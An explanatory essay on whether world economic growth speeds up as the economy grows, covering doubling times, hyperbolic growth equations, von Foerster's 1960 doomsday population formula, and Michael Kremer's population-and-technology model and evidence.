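# Does economic growth speed up as the world economy gets larger?

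## Growth rates, doubling times and the long record

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of all the goods and services the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. It has grown enormously since the end of the last ice age, and its growth rate has risen too. Output took more than a thousand years to double in early farming societies and now takes about twenty. Some economists think growth speeds up as the world economy gets larger, because a larger economy has more people who might invent a better plough or engine. Their ideas raise output, the extra output supports more people, and those people have more ideas. Other economists see a few separate jumps in the record, each with its own causes. Both groups must also explain why the acceleration stopped in the later twentieth century. Which explanation is right matters for forecasts of growth later this century and of AI's effect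 on the economy.

### Measuring growth

A growth rate is the proportional increase per year. An economy that produces 100 units one year and 103 the next grows at 3 percent, and so does one that goes from 1,000 to 1,030, though it adds ten times as much. The hypothesis concerns the growth rate of total output, which is roughly the growth rate of the population plus the growth rate of output per person.

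The doubling time is the number of years a quantity needs to double at its current growth rate. It is about 70 divided by the percentage rate, where the 70 comes from the natural logarithm of 2 (0.693). An economy growing at 3.5 percent a year doubles in 20 years, and one growing at 0.05 percent doubles in 1,400 years. Doubling times are more useful than rates for very long histories, because 0.05 percent and 0.5 percent both look close to zero even though the doubling times are 1,400 and 140 years.

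Exponential growth is growth at a constant rate, whatever the size reached. A virus whose carriers double in number every week is spreading exponentially, at 100 percent a week, and an economy that grows by 0.01 percent every year is also growing exponentially. In everyday speech the word means "very fast", a confusion that David Roodman, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, warns about in his essay *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). The world economy, by contrast, has on average taken less time to double as it has grown larger.

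### The record

| Period | Doubling time of world output | Growth rate per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 10,000 years ago | over 1,500 years | under 0.05% |
| Seventeenth century | about 150 years | about 0.5% |
| Twentieth century | about 15 years | about 4.7% |
| 2000 to 2019 | 19 years | about 3.7% |
| 2026 (forecast) | about 22 years | 3.2% |

The first three rows are round figures based on the series in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998), for which the economic historian Brad De Long multiplied estimates of population by estimates of income per person. The fifteen-year doubling time fits the boom after the Second World War better than the twentieth century as a whole. The row for 2000 to 2019 comes from Roodman, whose series allows a steadier comparison because it averages over longer stretches. In it, world output rises from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $741 billion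 in 1820 and $73.6 trillion in 2019 (all in 1990 dollars). Output therefore grew about 460-fold in the first 11,800 years, or nearly nine doublings averaging about 1,300 years each. It grew another hundredfold over the next two centuries, doubling every 30 years on average.

In the latest official forecast, published on 4 December 2026, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, raised its estimate of world growth to 3.2 percent for 2026 and 3.3 percent for each of the next two years, as The Business Times reported in *OECD lifts global growth forecasts as economy weathers energy shock* (2026). In October the International Monetary Fund had forecast 3.1 percent for 2026, after 3.5 percent in 2025, according to Business Standard's *AI investment props up global growth, but war, debt threaten outlook* (2026). These rates are much higher than those of any century before the twentieth,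 but lower than those of the postwar boom. Many economists would expect them to fall further. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), the technical paper behind his essay, Roodman describes the reasonable conventional view as convergence to 2.5 percent a year or less, since population growth is slowing and poorer countries will have less catching up to do.

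### Three claims about acceleration

People who say that economic growth has accelerated may mean any of three things, and the evidence is considerably stronger for some than for others.

The most modest claim is that growth is faster now than it was long ago, and it hardly needs historical data to support it. Jason Crawford, in the newsletter Roots of Progress, quotes a thought experiment by the Nobel laureate Paul Romer. If income per person was $40,000 in the year 2000 and had been growing at the modern rate of 2 percent for a thousand years, then income in the year 1000 was a hundredth of a cent, too little to survive on. Similarly, if total output had always grown at 3 percent a year, Roodman's figure for 2019 would imply that in about 1140 the entire world produced $400 worth of goods annually, which is his allowance for keeping one person alive. Growth must therefore have been much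 slower for most of history.

The claim that growth sped up continuously, a little with every increase in size, is stronger, and the table above cannot establish it. The rate may have crept upwards generation by generation, or it may have stayed flat for thousands of years, jumped, and stayed flat again. By Crawford's rough figures, the stone age economy grew by under 0.01 percent a year, farming societies by some fraction of 1 percent, and industrial ones by several percent. He takes this as gradual acceleration, but one would also expect three clusters of growth rates from three separate eras. Data fine enough to distinguish the two barely exist for the early period. The first two points in Roodman's series are 5,000 years apart, and a slow climb between them would leave the same two numbers as a sudden jump. Population figures raise a further doubt. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human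 Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) treats the earliest stretch of its population record as exponential growth, with a constant rate equivalent to a doubling about every 1,900 years, and finds acceleration only afterwards. For the recent period, continuous acceleration is false, because growth has slowed over the past half-century.

Even a perfect record of smooth acceleration would not show that the economy's size caused it, because size and date have risen together for most of history. If the real cause were writing, better government or a more favourable climate, growth rates would still rise with size, because all of these came late, when the economy was already large. Crawford argues for causation by listing ways in which a bigger economy could speed up its own growth: it has more surplus to spend on research, larger markets for new products, and better means of spreading knowledge.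 The list makes the claim plausible, but it does not measure how much of the acceleration came from size. Measuring that requires places or periods in which size and date did not rise together.

### An equation for growth that depends on size

A single equation covers both the hypothesis and its denial:

g = s × Y^B

Here g is the growth rate, Y is the size of the economy, s is a constant that sets the general pace, and B is the scale exponent, which measures how strongly the growth rate depends on size. If B is 0, Y^B is always 1, so the growth rate stays at s and growth is exponential. If B is 1, the growth rate is proportional to size, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. If B is 0.5, the economy must quadruple before its growth rate doubles. Growth is hyperbolic for any B above 0, meaning that its rate rises as a power of size.

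Growth is exponential when it works the same way at every scale. A savings account pays the same interest on each dollar however many dollars it holds, and a rabbit bears the same number of young whether there are ten other rabbits or ten thousand, as long as there is enough food. For B to be above 0, each unit of the economy has to produce more growth because the rest of the economy is larger.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord applies the same mathematics to the growth of AI capabilities. He writes the absolute increase per year as dA/dt = kA^r. The growth rate is this increase divided by A, so his r equals 1 + B. Growth is therefore exponential when r = 1 and hyperbolic when r is greater than 1.

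To see how much difference B makes, take two economies of size 1, both growing at 1 percent a year. One has B = 0 and the other has B = 0.5.

| Years from the start | Size if B = 0 | Size if B = 0.5 | Growth rate if B = 0.5 | Years left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1% | 200 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 4 | 2% | 100 |
| 150 | 4.5 | 16 | 4% | 50 |
| 175 | 5.8 | 64 | 8% | 25 |
| 187.5 | 6.5 | 256 | 16% | 12.5 |

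The two are almost indistinguishable for several decades, but by year 175 one is eleven times the size of the other. The last column gives the number of years until the divergence date, when the hyperbolic equation reaches infinity.

The time left follows from a small piece of calculus. The economy adds s × Y^(1+B) units of output per year, so it needs dY / (s × Y^(1+B)) years to grow by a tiny amount dY. Adding up those times from the present size Y₀ to infinity gives

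T = ∫ dY / (s × Y^(1+B)) = 1 / (B × s × Y₀^B) = 1 / (B × g)

where g is the growth rate today. At g = 1 percent and B = 0.5, that is 1 / (0.5 × 0.01), or 200 years. With B at 1 it would be 100 years, and with B at 0.1 a thousand.

Infinitely many doublings fit into 200 years in the example because each takes only about 0.71 times as long as the one before. The first takes 59 years, the next 41, then 29, then 21, and the sum of such a series is finite however many terms it has.

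These numbers are close to one reading of the historical data. *Historical economic growth trends*, by AI Impacts, a research group that works on forecasting AI, found that in De Long's series each doubling in the size of the world economy multiplied the absolute increase per year by between 2^1.5 and 2^1.75. Exponential growth would have multiplied it by 2. This puts B in the equation between 0.5 and 0.75. In the group's extrapolation, growth becomes infinite about 200 years after the rate reaches 1 percent.

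### What the infinity means

No economy can produce an infinite amount of anything, and Ord doubts that anyone working with such equations believes the infinity will occur. He compares it with singularities in physics, which physicists often take as signs of where a model must break down and something it left out must take over. The divergence date is therefore an upper limit on how long the equation can hold.

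Two derivations for human population show how the hyperbolic law might break down. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* observes that the characteristic time of hyperbolic growth shrinks towards zero, and that a population can hardly keep growing this way once the time left before divergence is comparable to a human life span. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives a hyperbolic law by assuming that people become slightly more productive as their numbers rise, and keeps only the first term of that effect. This approximation is good only while the effect is small, so the derivation fails near the divergence date, when the effect is large.

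The date of the divergence also varies with the period used to calculate it. AI Impacts got a date between 1700 and 2000 from growth data for 0 to 500 CE, around 2100 from data for 500 to 1000, and late in the twentieth century from data for 1300 to 1950. With the OECD's 3.2 percent and B = 0.5, the formula gives about 62 years until divergence, but it assumes that the growth rate is climbing along the curve, which it has not done for half a century.

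A hyperbolic equation can be useful for describing the past even if it eventually fails. It could fit several thousand years of growth well, and better than an exponential equation. Exponential growth would also eventually exhaust any finite world, yet people routinely use exponential equations for processes in their early stages.

Growth can also accelerate forever without reaching infinity at any finite date. Ord gives the case dA/dt = A log(A), in which each doubling of A adds a constant amount to the growth rate, whereas in a hyperbolic equation it multiplies the rate. If the rate rises from 1 percent to 2, 3 and 4 percent over successive doublings, these take roughly 70, 35, 23 and 18 years, and the sum of that series has no upper limit. The infinity therefore comes from modelling growth as a power of Y, and a historian could reject that form while accepting that size causes faster growth.

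### People, ideas and output

The size of the world economy can speed up its growth only if a larger population produces more useful ideas per year and those ideas make the population or the economy larger.

The link from people to growth depends on ideas being nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves no less of it for others. Every farmer alive can adopt the same crop rotation, for example. *The Post Science Paradigm of Scientific Discovery* (2025) summarises Romer's 1990 theory of growth as one in which the accumulation of nonrival ideas drives economic progress. Suppose that every million people come up with one useful method a year, and that everybody in their world can use it. A world of 10 million then gets ten new methods a year, and a world of 100 million gets a hundred. If each method raises output by the same small percentage, the larger world grows ten times as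 fast, which is the case B = 1. The real exponent could well be lower, because researchers duplicate each other's work and later ideas may be harder to find. A method also doesn't help people who never hear of it, and Crawford points out that in the stone age better tools spread mainly through the descendants of those who made them.

In a Malthusian economy, new ideas raise output, but the population grows to absorb the gain, so income per person hardly rises. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) summarises Thomas Malthus's 1798 account, in which population growth takes up gains in productivity and holds living standards at subsistence. A better plough yields more grain, so more children are born and more of them survive. They have to work the same amount of land, so each extra worker adds less than the one before. Grain per person drifts back to where it was, but the population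 stays larger. Output per person therefore looks flat until about 1800 even though technology was improving, so total output gives a better view of the early record.

Population can stand in for output before about 1800 if nearly everyone lived near subsistence, because world output was then roughly the number of people times a constant. Roodman's starting figure of $1.6 billion, for example, is 4 million people times $400 a year. The economist Robin Hanson (2000) relied on the same near-constancy, holding that reasonable population estimates give reasonable estimates of world product up to about 1500, when product per person began to rise. An output series made this way holds almost no information about early output beyond what is in the population series, so any evidence that growth of the ancient economy accelerated is evidence that population growth did.

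As societies grow richer, death rates fall first and birth rates later, a pattern called the demographic transition. Population grows very fast between the two declines. Once births fall too, the link from output to population weakens and finally reverses, so that higher income goes with fewer children and gains in output raise income per person instead of adding people. World population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020, according to Roodman, while growth in total output slowed much less. AI Impacts finds it unclear whether the historical acceleration came from the scale of the economy or the scale of the population, and thinks a profound slowdown is likely if it was population. In that case, output doubling much faster than every 10 to 20 years would require the large families that rich societies no longer have, unless machines could replace the missing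 people.

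## How population growth was first tied to population size, 1960 to 1993

Research on accelerating growth began with an equation for population that left out economic output. On 4 November 1960, *Science* published an article whose title included the date Friday 13 November 2026, when the human population would become infinite if it kept growing as it had for the previous two thousand years. The lead author was Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American physicist at the University of Illinois, who wrote it with two of his students. Roodman credits them with first noticing how well the long population record fits an equation in which the growth rate is a constant times a power of population size.

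### Coalitions against nature

In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) started from the way biologists model animal populations. A population's growth rate is its birth rate minus its death rate. In a limited environment, this rate usually falls as numbers rise, because the animals compete for food and predators find them more easily. If it falls by the same amount for each extra animal, the population follows an S-shaped curve and levels off, roughly as fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes do. Crowding also makes it easier to find a mate, but von Foerster, Mora and Amiot thought that competition more than cancelled this advantage.

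The authors argued that people are different because they can communicate. Animals that can't communicate well play a game against each other, in which one's gain is close to another's loss. People can form coalitions, and with good enough communication a whole population could act as a single player whose only opponent is nature. Each additional member might then make the coalition better at protecting everybody from hazards and improving living conditions. The authors saw the growth of cities and the spread of mass communication as signs that humans had been moving in this direction. They had no measure of coalitions, so their evidence for the hypothesis was how well the resulting equation fitted the population figures.

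Von Foerster and his students made the growth rate proportional to N^(1/k), where N is the population and k is a number to estimate from the data. In the notation g = s × Y^B, population takes the place of Y and the scale exponent B is 1/k. They collected 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958, and left out any that seemed to copy another. Their best fit was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.990

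where t is the calendar year. The exponent 0.990, with a margin of 0.009 either way, makes B about 1.01, so a population twice as large grew twice as fast. The typical deviation of the estimates from the curve was 7 percent.

The expression in brackets is the number of years left until the divergence date. The growth rate is 0.99 divided by that number, or 1.5 percent in 1960. Each doubling takes half the time left. (The paper prints the factor as 0.445, but its own equation gives 0.50.) From 1960 the population would need 33 years to double, then about 17, then about 8. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that by the end of 2025 the population would be doubling every six months, which is less time than a human pregnancy takes.

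The precise day was a joke. The decimal .87 does fall in mid-November, but the margin of error on the date was 5.5 years either way, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains in an interview with Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. Roodman suspects that von Foerster and his coauthors first chose the date informally and then fitted the other two numbers by ordinary regression, since fitting all three at once would have been laborious with the slide rules of the time.

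To show that the date was robust, von Foerster and colleagues calculated how closely earlier rulers could have predicted it from the population evidence of their own times. Charlemagne would have come within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30, while the uncertainty in 1960 was about 10 years. This improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the later forecasts also covered less time. The error was about a quarter of the time remaining for both Charlemagne and Elizabeth, and about a seventh for both Napoleon and the 1960 estimate.

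They also ran the formula backwards. It gives a believable population of about 200,000 a million years ago, but it puts a population of one some 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. They accepted that the equation must fail for the distant past, because its assumption about communication would be meaningless then.

### What happened to the forecast

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), by the economist Michael Kremer, lists actual population up to 1990. The last row uses the United Nations estimate of 8.2 billion people in 2024, as reported in IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*.

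| Year | Population by the 1960 formula | Actual population |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | 2.79 billion | 3.02 billion |
| 1970 | 3.28 billion | 3.69 billion |
| 1980 | 3.97 billion | 4.45 billion |
| 1990 | 5.03 billion | 5.33 billion |
| 2025 | 96 billion | about 8.2 billion |

For thirty years, the formula underestimated the world's population. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) is about an October 2026 essay in *Science* by the economist Javier Birchenall, who notes that the formula consistently beat the standard demographic projections of the 1960s and 1970s, which were too low. In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the mathematician Brad Willms found that population was still above the formula's prediction in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday date. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that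 the formula began to lose accuracy around 1993.

Growth rates departed from the formula much earlier than the totals did. In the 1960s the population grew by 2.0 percent a year, while the formula predicted 1.6 percent. In the 1970s both figures were 1.9 percent, but in the 1980s actual growth was 1.8 percent and the formula predicted 2.4 percent. The formula had therefore stopped working by about 1980, and its totals stayed close for another decade or so only because they had started out 8 percent too low. Since a growth equation can keep predicting totals well long after it has stopped predicting growth rates, accurate totals alone are weak evidence that it still holds.

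How well the formula fits the distant past also depends on the choice of population estimates. For the year 1, the formula gives 95 million people, whereas Kremer uses 170 million, from a later compilation.

Opinions differ on how seriously the authors meant their forecast. The article made a straightforward proposal to cut the birth rate to about half, or a little over two children per family, since nobody wanted to shorten lives. A control mechanism that the authors named a "peoplo-stat" would do this. The article also noted that space travel, then offered as an alternative, would work only if the travellers were not allowed to return. When mathematicians and demographers wrote to *Science* calling the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", the authors defended both the mathematics and the conclusions, according to MacEachern's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13,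 2026* (SciTechDaily, 2026). Luis Rocha, who talked to von Foerster about the paper, remembers its purpose as tongue-in-cheek in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* (2026). By his account, von Foerster wanted to show that a model with a fixed rule is hopeless for predicting a population that can adapt, and to get people to limit their numbers before the limits of a finite planet did.

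When the date came, the population was growing slowly and many governments were worried about too few births. According to MacEachern, the world's birth rate has fallen to slightly less than half its 1960 level, so the cut that von Foerster and his students asked for has happened without any central mechanism. Cohen says the prediction failed because von Foerster made no allowance for people choosing to have fewer children. That is true of the equation, but the article's last page is almost entirely about that choice. Birchenall makes the broader criticism that von Foerster took the demographic conditions of one period for permanent features of humanity. He gives the example of an observer in 200 BCE who, by extrapolating the trend since the start of farming, would have expected the population to reach today's level by the year 1000.

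An equation that relates population only to itself can't explain why births fell, because it leaves out income, food and technology. A theory that explained the fall would have to include them, and economists had begun to develop parts of one at about the time the article came out.

### Do more people invent more?

In 1960 the economist Simon Kuznets argued that a larger population has more geniuses, and that everyone can benefit from their discoveries. He also suspected that each person becomes more inventive in a larger population, because innovation is concentrated in cities, where thinkers meet more often and can specialise more narrowly. Julian Simon repeated Kuznets's first argument in books published in 1977 and 1981.

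Ester Boserup argued in 1965 that population pressure forces people to adopt more productive farming methods when their existing ones can't feed everyone. Kuznets also thought a larger population advances technology, but because it contains more potential inventors.

These accounts differ on how rising income should affect invention. If people innovate because they are short of food, they should innovate less as they get richer. Kremer rejects Boserup's mechanism because incomes and the pace of technological change have risen together over most of history. This objection applies mostly to the last few centuries, since income per person had hardly risen before then. Boserup could still be right about farming villages near subsistence.

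In 1988 Ronald Lee combined Malthus's claim that technology limits population with the claim that population advances technology. Together they make growth accelerate. Roodman explains that because Lee wrote his equations in logarithms, population and technology follow double exponentials, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Such growth speeds up forever without reaching infinity at any date, as in Ord's example. Lee's model also allowed advancing technology to slow population growth, which could explain why fertility has fallen since the 1950s. Kremer kept Lee's two links between population and technology but changed the form of the equations, and arrived at von Foerster's law.

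### Kremer's model, step by step

Kremer begins with output, which depends on technology, people and land:

Y = A × P^α × T^(1−α)

Here A is the level of technology, P is the population and T is the amount of land. The number α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much output rises with extra workers. Kremer often sets it to two thirds, which makes the exponent on land one third. Since the amount of land is fixed, he sets T to 1. Income per person is then Y/P, or A × P^(α−1). The exponent α − 1 is negative, so at a given level of technology, a larger population means lower income per person.

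Next he ties population to subsistence. There is some income, ȳ, at which births just match deaths. Above it the population grows and below it the population shrinks. In the simplest version this adjustment is instantaneous, so income always equals ȳ, and solving for the population gives

P = (A / ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

If α is two thirds, the exponent is 3. Suppose a better plough raises A by 1 percent. Income per person also rises by 1 percent, and the population starts to grow. Each extra 1 percent of people lowers income per person by a third of a percent, so the population has to grow by about 3 percent before income is back at subsistence. If technology doubles, the population ends up eight times as large. In general, the population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology.

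The remaining step is invention. Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are, and that an invention raises the productivity of everybody by some percentage. If q is research productivity per person,

growth rate of A = q × P

Putting the two growth rates together gives

growth rate of P = [q / (1−α)] × P

which is the equation g = s × Y^B with population as the measure of size and B equal to 1. Von Foerster and his students had found an exponent of 1.01 by fitting a curve. Kremer obtains 1 from assumptions about farming and invention, and each assumption is open to separate criticism. If technology instead improved at a constant rate regardless of population, the same steps would give exponential population growth.

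In Kremer's model, P counts everyone whose ideas can reach a place, even after a long delay. The model is therefore consistent with populous countries not being especially inventive, and with Belgium being richer than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo), which has more people. Both countries can use technology from the entire world, but they differ in education and institutions, which determine how well a country applies what others have invented. The model therefore does not predict which of two countries in contact with each other will grow faster.

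A more serious objection is that crowding may make people poorer, and poorer people may invent less. Kremer lets research productivity rise with income and works out when adding people would reduce total invention. If land's share of output is one third, this happens only if a person's chance of inventing something rises faster than the cube of income. If capital is included and land's share is a tenth, the chance would have to rise faster than the seventh power of income. Even then, the long-run result holds, because population in a Malthusian economy grows in response to better technology while income stays the same, so research productivity per person doesn't fall.

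### When ideas become harder to find

The assumption that every invention adds a fixed percentage is convenient, and it is also what makes the exponent exactly 1. Charles Jones, in work of 1992 that Kremer draws on, objected that rich countries had not seen productivity growth rise after the Second World War, although their populations had grown. He proposed a more general equation, in which the yearly increase in technology is

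dA/dt = q × P × A^φ

The new exponent φ describes how existing technology affects the search for new technology. If φ is 1, the percentage improvement in technology each year depends only on the number of people, as before. If φ is below 1, each further percentage point is harder to gain than the last. If φ is 0, for example, a given number of people adds the same amount of technology every year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total.

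In a Malthusian economy this weakens the effect of size without removing it. Dividing by A gives a technology growth rate of q × P × A^(φ−1). Subsistence makes A proportional to P^(1−α), and substituting this in gives a population growth rate proportional to

P^(1 − (1−α)(1−φ))

If φ is 0 and α is two thirds, the exponent is two thirds. A population that becomes eight times as large then grows four times as fast, compared with eight times as fast in the simple model. Including capital raises the exponent again, because people can accumulate more capital as output rises, so land is the only input that limits production. If land's share is a tenth, the exponent is 1 − 0.1, or 0.9. Growth is hyperbolic in all these cases. Ideas can become considerably harder to find and population growth will still speed up, as long as extra output leads to more people.

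Kremer generalises further by raising P to a power ψ in the research equation. A ψ above 1 means that people make each other more inventive, as Kuznets thought, and a ψ below 1 means that they duplicate each other's work. The scale exponent becomes ψ − (1−α)(1−φ). An observed exponent of 1 fits many combinations of ψ and φ, so the population record alone can't determine either value. If ψ is 0 and φ is 4, for example, the number of inventors has no effect on research, but existing technology speeds up further invention by enough to make population growth proportional to population.

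Kremer uses evidence from the twentieth century to rule out that case. If φ were 4, doubling the level of technology would multiply its growth rate by eight, but technology roughly doubled after the war without any such increase. Any φ above 1 would make growth rates rise faster and faster even with a constant population. Growth of income per person rose from 0.5 to 2 percent a year during the nineteenth century, so with φ above 1 it should have risen by more than another 1.5 points in the twentieth, to above 3.5 percent, and it did not. Kremer concludes that φ is at most 1, so the historical exponent requires ψ to be about 1 or more. He gets φ = 2/5 and ψ = 6/5 by combining the historical exponent with productivity growth of 2 percent and population growth of 1 percent in modern economies.

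The argument assumes that φ has stayed constant. But existing technology could have helped greatly in producing new technology until 1900 and helped less afterwards. Kremer admits that the population data can't rule this out, but thinks it implausible, since systematic science should have made one discovery more likely to lead to another.

### Why population growth slows down

Population can't adjust instantly, and the simple model fails when it requires population to adjust too quickly. In his full model, Kremer makes population growth depend on income. Population growth is zero at subsistence, rises as people become less poor, reaches a maximum, and then falls as richer parents have fewer children. His reasons for the fall include the higher value of parents' time, especially women's, and longer education.

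Income per person stays constant only if the population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. While the population is small, technology improves so slowly that an income barely above subsistence produces enough population growth. As the population increases, technology improves faster, and income has to be somewhat higher for the population to keep pace. Income therefore rises slowly for thousands of years. Eventually it passes the level at which population growth is highest. After that, the population can no longer keep pace, so income rises faster, and the higher income reduces births further.

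The same process thus produces the acceleration and its end. In 1993, Kremer expected the hyperbolic law for population to fail because of rising income and declining fertility rather than overcrowding or environmental collapse. In 2026, demographers explained its failure the same way. Population growth was already falling when Kremer wrote, which made the failure easier to anticipate. His model also does not predict when the turn comes, since that depends on the income at which parents begin to want fewer children.

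### The population record from a million years ago to 1990

Kremer's data begin a million years ago, with *Homo erectus*, and run to 1990 in 37 periods of very unequal length. The figures before 200 BCE come from archaeology and anthropology, and their reliability is disputed. In the simple model, the growth rate divided by population should be constant. The last column of the table below shows this ratio for some of his rows.

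| Year | Population (millions) | Growth per year until the next entry | Growth (%) per billion people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 0.0045% | 1.1 |
| 5000 BCE | 5 | 0.034% | 6.7 |
| 1000 BCE | 50 | 0.139% | 2.8 |
| 1 CE | 170 | 0.056% | 0.33 |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.189% | 0.71 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.249% | 0.59 |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.575% | 0.64 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.831% | 0.51 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.015% | 0.67 |
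| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.810% | 0.41 |

From 1500 to 1960 the population rose by a factor of 7.1 and its growth rate by a factor of 8.1, which is almost in proportion. From 1960 to 1980 the population rose by almost half, but its growth rate fell by a tenth. Between 1000 and 1960 the last column mostly stays between 0.5 and 0.7, although population growth stopped in the thirteenth century, during the Mongol conquests, and between 1600 and 1650, during the Thirty Years' War and the fall of the Ming dynasty. The Black Death made growth slightly negative in the fourteenth century.

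The earlier rows fit much less well. From 1000 BCE to 1500 CE, the population grew 8.5-fold, but its growth rate less than doubled. Growth was slower throughout the first millennium CE than between 1000 and 500 BCE, when there were far fewer people. From the rows for 5000 BCE to 1500 CE alone, one would conclude that growth speeds up with population size, but much less than proportionally.

Kremer tests the law by regressing the population growth rate, in percent, on population, in billions. If population size has no effect, the coefficient on population should be zero and the constant positive. If the growth rate is proportional to size, the coefficient should be positive and the constant zero.

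| Periods used | Number of periods | Coefficient on population | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All, equal weights | 37 | 0.524 | 0.026 |
| After 200 BCE, equal weights | 27 | 0.537 | 0.033 |
| All, long periods weighted more | 37 | 0.504 | 0.037 |
| After 200 BCE, long periods weighted more | 27 | 0.548 | 0.038 |
| Evenly spaced, 200 BCE to 1990 | 11 | 1.11 | 0.155 |

Each extra billion people is associated with population growth about half a percentage point faster, and in most versions the constant is indistinguishable from zero. The coefficient is higher for evenly spaced periods because each lasts about 200 years, and under the model growth speeds up a good deal within that time. Population series by three other scholars give coefficients of 0.50, 0.52 and 0.82. Kremer's estimates of the scale exponent itself range from 0.91 to 1.43, depending on the periods and weights,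 and he advises treating them with caution.

The equal-weights regression accounts for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates despite fitting the early rows poorly, because early growth rates are all tiny. For 5000 BCE, a coefficient of 0.524 implies growth of 0.0026 percent a year. Kremer's table lists 0.034 percent, thirteen times as much, but the difference is only 0.03 percentage points and hardly affects the overall fit. The overall fit depends mainly on the last two centuries. Giving more weight to long periods partly corrects this, and Kremer defends it on the ground that passing shocks have less effect on growth averaged over a long period.

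Kremer also checks whether the trend appears only after the industrial revolution. Average population growth was under 0.00073 percent a year from 200,000 to 10,000 BCE, 0.037 percent from then until the year 1, and 0.073 percent from the year 1 to 1600. When all periods are weighted equally, the effect of population is statistically significant from 4000 BCE until the Roman Empire begins to decline in the second century, then gains and loses significance with the wars and plagues of the next fifteen hundred years. When periods are weighted by length, it is significant at all times after 4000 BCE. Tests for a sudden break have mixed results. The full record shows no break at 1800, but a break can appear there if the data stop at 1960, and some versions of the tests suggest that growth before 200 BCE was higher than the later relationship implies. Kremer wonders whether people were still settling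 new land then, or whether biological evolution was contributing.

Random errors in the population figures would, if anything, hide the effect. If a compiler underestimates the population in one year, growth from that year to the next entry will look too fast, which makes small populations appear to grow quickly.

This evidence does not separate the effect of population size from the effect of time. Kremer tested the calendar year as a rival explanation, and it fit poorly because population and its growth rate rose faster and faster, while the year increases at a constant pace. However, an exponential function of the year can eliminate population's explanatory power if its rate is chosen to fit. Kremer replies that few obvious economic variables grew exponentially over the period, and that a simple theory that fits so much history is preferable to a series of special explanations. That is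 a reason to take the theory seriously, but it doesn't settle whether growth rose because of population size or the passage of time. Separate regressions for Europe, China and India also show growth rising with population, but they are of limited help because the three regions exchanged inventions for most of the period and their populations rose over the same centuries.

### Regions that the rising sea separated

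At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BCE, melting ice raised the sea and flooded the land bridges between several inhabited regions, which then had almost no contact for more than eleven thousand years. Kremer treats this separation as a natural experiment. The regions began with similar technology and, he assumes, with populations in proportion to their land, so the larger ones had more potential inventors. By 1500, just after Columbus, every region had had about the same amount of time to develop. Differences between them therefore can't come from the date, an advantage this comparison has over any regression on the world's population.

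| Region | Land (million km²) | Population around 1500 (millions) | People per km² | People per km² by Kremer's equation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eurasia and Africa | 83.98 | 407 | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| The Americas | 38.43 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.69 | 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.0012 to 0.005 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.00068 | 0 | 0 | – |

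In 1500, regions with more land had more advanced technology. Eurasia and Africa were the most advanced. The Americas had farming, cities and the elaborate calendars of the Aztecs and Maya. Mainland Australians were hunters and gatherers. The Tasmanians lacked even some mainland technologies, including boomerangs, spear-throwers, stone tools with handles and the means to make fire. The last inhabitants of nearby Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea had isolated them. Kremer also cites Britain and Japan, which were less isolated. Britain fell behind the continent after losing its land link around 5500 BCE, and immigrants later brought farming and metalworking. Japan's early inhabitants also lagged behind the mainland until people arrived from there with more advanced technology.

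If technology were unrelated to initial population, the chance that the four regions still inhabited in 1500 would be ranked by technology in the observed order would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included. These odds assume that every order was equally likely, which is unreasonable because the regions differed in more than size. Athenarium, an online collection of essays, cites Jared Diamond's argument that Eurasia had an early start because farming first arose in the Fertile Crescent, whereas mainland Australia had no major crops or animals that people could domesticate. Australia might therefore have stayed behind even with a much larger population.

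Land area makes this problem worse, because large areas tend to have more species. A big continent therefore has more candidates for crops and livestock as well as more potential inventors. Area could have produced the same ranking through useful species such as wheat and horses, even if the number of people had no effect. Flinders Island adds little evidence that ideas mattered, since one bad winter or an epidemic can wipe out a few families on a small island.

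The last column of the table shows the densities the model predicts, which is a stricter test than ranking the regions. Kremer gives all regions the same starting density, 0.031 people per square kilometre, and sets the growth constant to match the density of Eurasia and Africa in 1500. He then calculates the densities of the other regions. The model predicts almost no growth in Australia and Tasmania since the ice age, which is about right. For the Americas, it predicts less than a sixth of the estimated density. The predicted density for the Americas rises to about 0.2 if he starts from a larger world population and treats Africa south of the Sahara as a separate region, since there was so little contact across the desert.

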